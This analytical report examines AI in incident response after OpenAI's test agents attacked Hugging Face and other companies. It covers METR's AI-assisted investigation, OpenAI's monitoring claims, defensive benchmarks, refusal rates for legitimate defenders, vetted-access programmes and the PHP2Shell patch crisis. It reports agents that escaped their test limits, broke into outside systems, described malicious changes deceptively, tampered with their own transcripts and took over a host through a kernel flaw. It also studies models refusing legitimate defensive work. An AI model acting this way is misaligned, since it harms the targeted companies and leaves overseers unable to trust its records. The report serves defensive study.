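The reconstruction was fast but not necessarily complete. Hugging Face counts only the actions it was "able to recover", and nobody knows how many it missed. Swarm traces later uncovered public links that Hugging Face had not found, and Hugging Face also mistook hundreds of agents for one. OpenAI's later account, based on its own records, confirmed the main stages of the attack, so the AI seems to have been more reliable about what happened than about who did it.

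The agents also left confusing material behind. According to SANS's training course *SEC536*, the records contained test code that resembled rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in a system. An analyst who mistook this code for real rootkits could spend days looking for malware that was never installed. SANS recommends rebuilding machines from copies known to be clean instead of trying to trace an attack path that may not exist. That is sensible advice for restoring a service safely, but a company that has to tell customers what an intruder read still needs to reconstruct what happened.

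### What AI analysts cost and where they went wrong

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows in more detail how AI does this kind of work, because METR described its analysts' mistakes. METR used roughly $400,000 in model credits, or about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

People could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in the six days the investigators had. Even at one million tokens per transcript, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. At $60 an hour, the rate for professionals in the university hacking study, the reading would cost $3.9 million. METR says a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

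But the AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also created work for the investigators. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

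Some searches returned many false positives, and others missed relevant behavior. When METR had the model look for agents that had considered warning a human, it returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. An early search for deception missed the agents' tampering with their own records, which METR found only in later work.

The model also accepted the attackers' point of view too readily. The agent that proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository had given it a harmless-looking description, but the AI analyst's report did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case. The second analyst suggested that the first had overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that either analyst had lied, but was not confident it would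 have noticed a lie.

METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Better instructions helped somewhat. Results were more reliable for questions whose answers the investigators could check. To test how complete their transcripts were, they had an AI analyst try to identify who sent each of 100 random messages, and it found the exact action behind 93 of them. They also had AI estimate the time of each action and compared about 139,000 estimates with known times. The median error was 12 seconds, although the largest was about nine hours and the test was weighted towards stretches where many times were already known.

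Hugging Face may have had a better experience than METR because the AI's findings were easier to check. A responder can test whether a credential on the AI's list works, or look up a command in a second log. METR was asking why agents had acted as they did, and could often check the answer only by reading a long transcript.

AI also could not make up for missing evidence. METR had only about 285 transcripts during its first two visits. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. The investigators revised their report substantially after they received a larger set.

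The transcripts were not fully trustworthy, because attacking agents had altered small parts of some of them. An agent's own record is therefore not proof of what it did, and investigators need a second record that the agent could not change, such as network logs stored on a separate system. The logs that Hugging Face recovered from the outside machine are also worth comparing with the platform's own records, because the agents had controlled that machine.

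OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about how far the tampering went. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received. OpenAI does not say whether they do, which makes its claims about monitoring harder to judge.

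### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught the agents?

OpenAI says that if the monitoring it uses now had been running in July, it would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system uses AI to examine an agent's written reasoning, its actions and their order for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and attempts to get around security. OpenAI also monitored reasoning before the attack, but focused more on its staff's use of coding agents than on research runs.

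The claim is believable. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face, so a monitor that read this could easily have detected a problem. But OpenAI tested its system on an attack it had already studied, and it says that hindsight helped it improve its searches for this kind of behaviour. Detecting an attack that nobody has seen yet would be a harder test.

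OpenAI's report gives no test data for the claim. It does not identify the activity that would have triggered the page or give the monitor's false alarm rate. These details are especially important here because the agents were supposed to be hacking, so the monitor has to distinguish an agent attacking its practice target from one attacking a real company, across tens of thousands of runs. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 runs, staff would receive 300 false alarms. METR did not check the claim because its agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's safeguards.

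A warning "more than a day" ahead would also have been too late for some of the victims. An alert one day before the agents first read Hugging Face's files would have come on 10 July, after they had broken into the application on Modal and used someone else's account at Organization 1. An alert early on 8 July, when the agents first reached the internet, could have protected all three victims, but OpenAI does not say that its system would have reacted then.

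An alarm also has to lead someone to stop the tests, and the one on 27 June did not. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it expects them to pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may matter more than the monitor, because in June the staff had the information and still chose not to stop. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

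An hour would have been quick enough to prevent most of the damage in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one worker to several groups of machines. It would not have prevented the first theft, because the agents shared the stolen credentials within half an hour.

OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. These experiments were also done in hindsight, which weakens them as evidence. However, blocking an action in advance does not depend on a person responding to an alert.

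Few defenders could copy this approach. OpenAI can read its agents' reasoning because it runs them, but a platform under attack usually sees only the requests it receives and the commands run on its machines. OpenAI's monitoring results are therefore weak evidence of how well Hugging Face or Larkfield could detect the same agents.

### What independent tests have measured

Researchers have tested AI more on hacking than on the work of a security centre, but several benchmarks now cover defence. In ExCyTIn-Bench (2025), an agent answers questions about eight re-enacted attacks by searching about 923,000 rows of logs. CyberSOCEval (2025) uses mostly multiple-choice questions, which offer possible answers that a real analyst wouldn't have. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises that format because a model doesn't have to find the evidence in raw records.

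Newer benchmarks more closely resemble the work of investigating an intrusion. In SecLog-Bench, published in October 2026, eight models received bundles of records from 29 simulated attack scenarios. They had to decide whether each bundle showed preparation, an attack being carried out, a successful result, or too little evidence to tell. The best model was right on 96 of 216 bundles, or 44.4%. Guessing would score about 25%, because the four answers were equally common.

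Wang and colleagues also compared the models' reasoning with explanations that people had checked. The best score was 54.9 out of 100, and some correct answers came from faulty reasoning. This matters in triage because responders rely on the explanation to decide what to shut down. Unlike real defenders, the models worked from records that the researchers had already identified as related to the attack and linked across logs.

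In APTInvestBench, the agent has to do that search itself. APT stands for advanced persistent threat, a skilled group that stays inside a network for a long time. Wang and colleagues, a different team, used published reports to reconstruct 56 attacks and hid them among ordinary activity in 16.4 million log records. An agent starts with three leads, only one of which comes from the attack, and has to write a report that cites the records behind each finding.

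The main tests used eleven models and ten of the 56 attacks. On average, the agents found enough evidence for 44.3% of the attackers' actions that could be proved from the logs, but their reports cited enough for only 25.0%. Part of the difficulty is that 70% of the actions needed at least two records to prove. For example, one record might show that a numbered process created a file, while another shows which program had that number.

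The results also depended on which logs were available. When the researchers removed the network records and left only the computers' own logs, the average score fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But the agents no longer documented 35.5% of the actions they had properly documented before, even though the remaining logs could still prove them. They documented other actions instead, which kept the average steady. Some of this may be chance, since each result came from a separate run. Either way, a company that runs an AI investigation once could get a convincing report that leaves out important parts of the attack.

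These scores cast some doubt on whether Hugging Face's reconstruction is complete, but they do not contradict its account. The company's engineers worked alongside the AI, knew their own systems and could ask further questions, whereas the benchmark agents worked alone. The logs in APTInvestBench are also artificial. Language models have done better at some narrower tasks. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes a model that, with no retraining for the task, matched the strongest agent submitted to CAGE-2, a contest in defending a simulated network.

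False alarms are harder to judge from these tests. SecLog-Bench contains only records from attacks, so it can't measure how often a model mistakes normal activity for an intrusion. The main score in APTInvestBench measures how much of the attack an agent documents, with no penalty for flagging a harmless program as malicious. Neither benchmark's score measures how long a responder would take to act on the result.

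Alert triage is also little studied. It is the subject of 2% of papers in the same survey, compared with 13% for investigating incidents and 22% for analysing logs and network traffic. The most useful evidence would come from working security centres that measured how many attacks they caught, how often they paged staff over false alarms and how quickly staff responded, with and without AI. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's report includes such a comparison.

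Hatagale suggests that companies replay the recorded July attack through their own detection tools and note which of the 17,600 actions first sets off an alarm. They would also check whether the same alarm goes off during a normal working day. This test has the same hindsight problem as OpenAI's claim, because a company can adjust its tools until they catch this particular attack. But it would at least produce a false-alarm rate alongside the detection time.

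## Do safeguards on commercial models hinder defenders?

Hugging Face began analysing the July attack with leading models, which it accessed through their developers' commercial services. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

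### What the refusals cost

The refusals drew more attention than the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, as saying the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a company under attack can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged.

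It is unclear how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the number of blocked requests or the time lost, and The Stack notes that the company did not name the models that refused. Forlini writes that Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but the company mentions using it only for the later analysis. The refusals hindered the investigation, but there is no public evidence that they gave the agents more time inside its systems.

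Using its own machines also let Hugging Face avoid sharing stolen credentials with an outside provider. The attackers' records referred to credentials they had taken, some of which might still have worked. Sending out those records would have created more copies while the company was trying to regain control of the credentials. Hugging Face also didn't know yet who had attacked it. If one of the hosted models was OpenAI's, Hugging Face would have been sending its evidence to the company whose agents had broken in.

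### Why responders look like intruders

Suppose Larkfield Albums, the invented photo-book company, finds a strange picture among its uploads. An engineer gives the file to a chatbot and asks what it does to the program that shrinks pictures. An intruder whose picture had failed to work might send the same file with the same question, and a good answer would help the intruder fix the picture. The file doesn't show who employs the person asking or who owns the server, which are the facts that distinguish the engineer from the intruder.

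If a filter accepted the engineer's explanation of the situation, attackers could get past it by lying. The spies behind GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for security firms, and the attacker in Mexico claimed to be doing authorised research.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how three models from 2024 handled 2,390 requests from student teams defending live systems in a US competition. The models refused or evaded 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for hardening systems (closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them). It was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% for the rest.

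The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the explanations from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the difference wasn't simply due to students explaining themselves more when they asked for something risky. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to treat claims of authorisation as a trick.

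The models refused none of the requests for log analysis, the work Hugging Face was trying to do. Hugging Face's logs were full of working attack code, so refusals probably depend more on the material submitted than on what the task is called. The study's models are also old by now, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often current services block defenders.

Refusals could be a bigger problem for defensive agents than for human defenders. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can reword a refused request, whereas an agent working alone may fail silently and report that it has finished. The agent's standing instructions will probably include a statement that it is authorised, and such statements made refusals more likely in the study.

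### Vetted access

A provider can supply the missing facts by checking in advance who its customers are. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak programme, and Anthropic does it through its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Approved users get fewer refusals. The table gives the programmes' terms as of early December 2026. In it, "penetration testing" means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

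| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main conditions | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | Organisations and adults | Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key; organisations may have to pass a business check | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger checks, single sign-on | None given |
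| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Paid plan, identity or business check, multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least every seven days | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Proof of testing work, background checks, at most 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
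| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government, at most 25 users | None |

A company in Hugging Face's position would need only Daybreak Blue or Defense Access. From 15 December, Anthropic will also require Defense Access customers to use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived access keys.

Neither company lists a faster route for an applicant that is under attack. Anthropic has shortened its target for Defense Access, which was seven business days in October. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an OpenAI guide, states that changes to an approved organisation's settings take effect within about 15 minutes, but it sets no deadline for approval.

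Approval can be quick. Claude blocked a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) one morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon, but this is one person's experience with an earlier version of the programme. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its programme. That was the day after OpenAI discovered its agents' role, and eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

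Even a two-day wait for approval would have been too long for Hugging Face in July. If it had applied as soon as the agents first read its files, early on Saturday 11 July, the answer would have come about a day after they gained control of several clusters. Defenders therefore need to apply before they are attacked. Both companies were already running vetted-access programmes in April.

Approved defenders still face obstacles. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so a responder who needs fewer refusals has to use an older model such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI also warns that its systems may still block approved work and that Daybreak is not available in every region. OpenAI once removed some individuals' access because of an error in its verification process and told them to apply again.

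A small company would probably hire outside responders, who face further restrictions. Anthropic requires a security firm to get separate approval, which takes about a week, before using this access for clients. OpenAI does not let firms use ordinary Daybreak access for customers and refers them to a partner programme.

Defenders who use vetted access also lose the benefit of keeping the evidence in-house. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data to check for misuse, though some customers are exempt. OpenAI doesn't automatically waive data retention either.

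Another approach gives defenders a model's results without letting them use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which the model runs in the background and the customer receives only a particular output, such as an alert or a suggested fix. This makes misuse harder, because the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. But it helps only with jobs that someone has already built a product for, and a responder facing a new kind of attack often needs to ask new questions.

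Cost is another barrier. To lower it, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and technical support, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

### Looser filters for everyone

Developers could also block fewer requests. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. For Claude Fable 5, it made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

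Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 10,000 requests a day that contain attack code, 100 of them from attackers. A strict filter blocks 95 of the attackers' requests but also a fifth of the other 9,900, or 1,980. A looser filter blocks 80 of the attackers' requests and a twentieth of the others, or 495. The looser filter therefore lets through 1,485 more legitimate requests a day and 15 more harmful ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the model could help with those 15 harmful requests, so a developer has reason to be stricter with a more capable model.

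Political pressure has also made filters stricter. In June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic re-released both models after the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that US government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", and that Anthropic admitted the safeguards would flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that Fable's filter blocks. When Willison asked Fable 5 to proofread his article about the Hugging Face attack, he was moved to a weaker model.

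Some of these false alarms may be temporary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes post-launch changes that let the biology filter allow many more harmless requests. A more accurate filter can help defenders without helping attackers, but accuracy may be harder to achieve in security, where a responder and an intruder can send exactly the same text.

### An open-weight model in reserve

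Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it. No provider can then refuse the work or close the account. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Delangue told Forlini.

The company needs suitable hardware and someone who can run the model, both hard to arrange during an attack. Hugging Face already had both. In the comments on its disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without a large AI server could do the same. Another replied that four "sparks", apparently small desktop AI computers, were enough for GLM-5.2. Neither said how long those machines would take to process 17,000 events.

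Open models may also become harder to use legally. Axios reported in July that the Trump administration was considering banning open-source models (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*).

Supporters of open models treat the July attack as proof of their case. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by deeplearning.ai, argues that a closed model caused the attack, other closed models refused to help the defenders, and an open model helped them. Critics reply that open models also help attackers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports one company's argument that Hugging Face distributes models with no safety layer, and that users downloaded these models 22 million times in 30 days. That number doesn't show how many people downloaded them or what they did with them. Delangue and the critics agree that these models will do what closed ones refuse to do.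 Hugging Face's business depends on people using open models.

### Do attackers escape the safeguards?

Hugging Face complained of an "asymmetry" in which its own work ran into filters while the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". At the time, it assumed the attacker was using either an open-weight model or a hosted model whose safeguards someone had evaded.

OpenAI had switched off its filters for a test, and most of the agents ran on an internal model that outsiders could not use. The attack therefore shows that safeguards can block a defender, but not that they fail to stop outside attackers. OpenAI says its production filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, which fits the benchmark results, where the filters blocked most attempts at the start. It's less certain that the filters would have caught every later step at Hugging Face, because logging in with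 a stolen credential can look like ordinary administration.

Other cases, such as GTG-1002 and the breach in Mexico, are better evidence that attackers can get help from commercial models. But these attackers risked being detected and cut off by the provider, which users of open-weight models do not. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 through its own service and could cut it off.

Open-weight models offer attackers a more dependable way around safeguards. A May 2026 investigation, reported by Forkast, found that people could remove the protections from major open-weight models within minutes. Attackers who use these models give up some ability, because the strongest models have been closed ones, but the gap is shrinking. Forlini reports that when GLM-5.2 came out in June, it was considered on a par with GPT-5.5, though this was a general comparison and not a test of hacking. In August OpenAI expected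 that outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon" match the abilities its agents had shown.

Safeguards therefore do hinder defenders more than attackers, but the difference is smaller than Hugging Face first suggested. They keep many attackers from using the best models for a while, though attackers can avoid safeguards entirely by using less capable models. Defenders can also avoid them if they prepare in advance, but small companies seldom do.

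### The case for stronger filters

People who want stronger safeguards value this delay. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders may have a brief advantage. OpenAI wants to equip them to find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. Combining filters for the public with vetted access for defenders suits this aim, as long as defenders are approved in time.

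Anthropic has gone further by pausing the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. The decision suggests that Anthropic does not trust its current filters to prevent misuse of more capable models. Defenders without special access will have to wait for the new models until the pause ends.

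If Anthropic only widens its filters' safety margin, it will turn away more defenders like Hugging Face's responders. A filter that considered a customer's verified identity, or judged what the model was about to produce as well as what the customer had sent, could stop more attackers without turning away more defenders. But neither kind of filter would affect someone running an open-weight model at home, so the pause gains time only while those models remain behind commercial ones.

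## Does AI close weaknesses before attackers use them?

AI now finds software flaws much faster than people can repair them. Attackers can exploit a flaw until the organisations that use the software install a fix, so finding flaws faster doesn't protect anyone by itself.

Suppose a researcher's agent discovers the flaw in the picture program at Larkfield Albums, the invented photo-book company. The researcher confirms that an attacker could exploit it and reports it privately to the people who maintain the program. They write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else, and release a new version. Until Larkfield installs that version, an attacker who finds the flaw independently can exploit it. The release also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw. Google has already caught Russian-speaking attackers using an automated system that does this.

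### Finding flaws and proving they are real

In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the US military's research agency, DARPA, tested how much of this work software could do alone. In the final, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. But a team could score points without any maintainer accepting its repair.

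Models have since become much better at exploiting flaws. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The ability to exploit flaws also helps defenders, because a working exploit shows a maintainer that a flaw is real and serious.

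Many reports lack such proof. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the security team for PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, receives far more reports now that AI has made them much easier to write. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that described no real vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or could not be reproduced. The team spends as long ruling out a crash it can't reproduce as it does confirming a real flaw.

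The PHP team also uses a restricted OpenAI model to check reports. The model traces each claimed attack through PHP's code and groups reports with the same cause. People still try to reproduce every problem, decide how severe it is, and write or review every fix. The team still had a backlog in October.

### Project Glasswing's record

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source projects for flaws, and it keeps a public ledger of the results. A message on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, quoted the ledger as of 22 May. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects, and knew of fixes for 97 of them. It had found more flaws than it had reported, because people had to review each one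 first, which Anthropic called the "rate limiting step".

By November the maintainers had a much longer queue of reported flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The table compares these counts with those from DARPA's contest and from a public tally by Trail of Bits, a security company that also searches open-source software with AI.

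| Effort | Flaws found or reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's final, planted flaws | 54 | 43 | 80% |
| Glasswing, 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Glasswing, November 2026 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| Trail of Bits, 70 codebases | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |

Between the two Glasswing counts, Anthropic reported almost 3,500 more flaws and maintainers fixed 120 more, or roughly 20 a month. At that pace, fixing the other 4,866 would take about 20 years. The backlog is probably smaller than that number, because some reports will need no fix and maintainers may have repaired some flaws without telling Anthropic. Many reports are also recent, so maintainers have had little time to act on them.

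VulnCheck doubts the quality of the reports as well. Five months into the project, it counted 202 fixed findings across 113 projects, and more that were withdrawn or duplicates. It therefore questions Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real. VulnCheck also cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl. Of five findings that Mythos reported in curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Duplicates take time to review, but they can still describe real flaws, so VulnCheck's count doesn't disprove Anthropic's figure.

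Trail of Bits has a higher share of fixes. It links to proposed code changes for flaws on its list, and another 213 fixes were waiting for maintainers to accept them. Including a fix with a report probably saves maintainers work, but the projects and flaws differ too much for a fair comparison. Trail of Bits' total also includes reports that it or the maintainers closed during triage.

The ledger covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out much of what AI has done for commercial software. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Oracle moved to monthly fixes for critical flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026). In October Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reports in *Microsoft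 Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). These companies pay staff to repair their products and can release the fixes themselves, whereas many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

Anthropic limits the danger of the backlog by withholding a project's name and the type of flaw until the project has a fix. This works only as long as nobody else finds the same flaw.

### The PHP emergency

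PHP powers about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Both came from mistakes in how PHP handles memory when a request fails partway through. In the worst case, an attacker could run code on a web server without logging in.

The developers had known about part of the problem for two years. One of them noticed it in 2024 while repairing a flaw found by an outside audit, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The team suspected that an attacker could exploit it but found no way to do so. Every fix they considered had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or creating new ways to crash a server. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work repeatedly stalled, a delay the foundation calls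 "a structural failure".

AI helped outsiders prove that the problem was serious. The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The foundation then made the repair its top security priority, and several people worked on it full time.

Calif took 12 days to find and report the attack, and the fix took another 71. If Calif had found it instantly, the fix would have arrived less than two weeks sooner. The long delay since 2024 was mostly spent agreeing on a repair, which faster discovery would not have shortened.

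*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how the developers planned to get fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' official identification numbers began circulating online. The team brought the release forward by a day. One developer published the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

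As a precaution, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026), and European governments took servers offline. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) says the leak turned a routine fix into an emergency, but Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held and prevented many break-ins. Both can be right, since attackers could learn from the leak that serious flaws existed without learning how to exploit them.

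### What attackers did with the PHP flaws

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes. The identification numbers had not leaked yet, so that leak cannot explain the attempt. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Calif and OpenAI had independently found the same cause, so a third discovery is plausible. If attackers did find the flaws themselves, keeping unfixed flaws secret is less protective than Anthropic assumes in its ledger.

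More attempts followed. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that decoy servers received suspicious requests from nine internet addresses over 48 hours, the earliest about 16 hours before the fixes. Nobody could break into these decoys, so the requests are evidence only of attempts. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports "mass activity" soon after the release, which also refers to attempts.

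By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. That day the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws. Alspach (2026) notes in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence of breaches by then and thought none of the publicly available exploits worked.

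Later accounts are more alarming but hard to assess. Ferreira's (2026) headline, in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes an exploit that "ravages servers", which goes well beyond the October evidence. OffSeq lists compromised Palo Alto Networks devices among the confirmed attacks. If that is correct, there were victims even without mass exploitation.

Website operators had trouble installing the fixes. InfoQ reports that they spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, though he considers these low risk unless strangers can reach them. The flaws affected versions as old as 5.4, but OffSeq lists fixes only for 7.4 and later. Anyone with an older version had to upgrade, which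 can break a website. At the end of October, Whittaker wrote that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched.

Another PHP flaw became public two days after the emergency release. PHP's developers left it for a routine update because it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). They planned the fix for 19 November, 27 days after the flaw became public (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

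On 19 November the developers fixed seven critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw, reported four days later, reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). So a site that had promptly installed the October fix still wasn't safe.

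In December Irei asked whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The lack of mass attacks doesn't show which it was, because the fast patching and the shutdowns may have prevented them. The flaws were also difficult to exploit. Whittaker's "We got lucky" seems fair, since the next flaw of this kind could be easier to exploit.

### More recorded flaws, and more that attackers use

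By mid-November 2026, the world's security organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

The percentage has stayed steady, but the total number of flaws has grown considerably. In 2026 the percentage amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws. In 2025, when fewer than 50,000 flaws were recorded, it would have amounted to fewer than 700. If the percentage is accurate for both years, the number of flaws that attackers use has at least doubled. The number of attacks has not necessarily doubled, because one flaw can affect a single company or thousands.

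These totals don't show how many attacks AI has prevented. The other 98.6% includes flaws that defenders fixed in time, flaws that no attacker wanted to use, and flaws that attackers have exploited without anyone noticing yet. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare how long similar flaws stayed open on real systems with and without AI.

More discoveries also mean more work for the people who install fixes. A total of 100,000 flaws by mid-November averages over 300 new ones a day. A company has to work out which of them affect its software and which to fix first.

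On 19 July, agents running on one of OpenAI's own machines noticed that the Linux software beneath their sandbox had a recently published flaw. OpenAI reports that the agents found a public exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine. It does not say whether a fix was available at the time.

### Attacking one's own systems continuously

Searching a program's code cannot reveal every weakness in the system that runs it. OpenAI therefore recommends that organisations continuously attack their own production systems with AI agents. Companies already hire groups of people, called red teams, to attack their systems, but usually only occasionally.

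The test starts with a rule that should always hold. At Larkfield, one such rule might be that the picture program can never reach the customer database. Larkfield's engineers would give an agent the same access as an intruder who had taken over the picture program, and tell it to reach a dummy customer record. If the agent succeeds, the engineers can see from its log which permission or credential let it through. They close that route, then run the test again after every change to the system.

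Frequent tests catch new mistakes sooner. If mistakes appear at random times and the test always finds them, a yearly test leaves each one undiscovered for six months on average, and a weekly test for three and a half days. But if engineers then take a month to repair each mistake, testing daily instead of weekly shortens the total time it stays open by only about three days.

Repeated runs can also make up for an agent's unreliability. If an agent has a 30% chance of noticing a certain mistake in each run, ten independent runs have about a 97% chance of finding it (1 − 0.7^10). But runs of the same agent are not fully independent. In the university hacking study, ARTEMIS missed a weakness on a graphical web page because it worked through text commands, so ten more runs might all have missed it too. A test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure.

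OpenAI's report gives no measured results for continuous testing, such as how many broken rules its agents have found, how many of these were false alarms or how long the repairs took. OpenAI's existing security teams are carrying out the first assessments, and the company is still working towards tests that agents run continuously.

The university study is the closest available measurement of this. An agent found real weaknesses in a working organisation, but the study was a single test. It did not measure whether the university fixed those weaknesses, or whether repeated tests kept the network safer.

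The July attack also led to repairs. In the release notes for a new version of Artifactory, the package store that OpenAI's agents broke into, JFrog credits OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026). But OpenAI's agents had already attacked outside companies by then, so this case does little to show that AI can close weaknesses before attackers use them.

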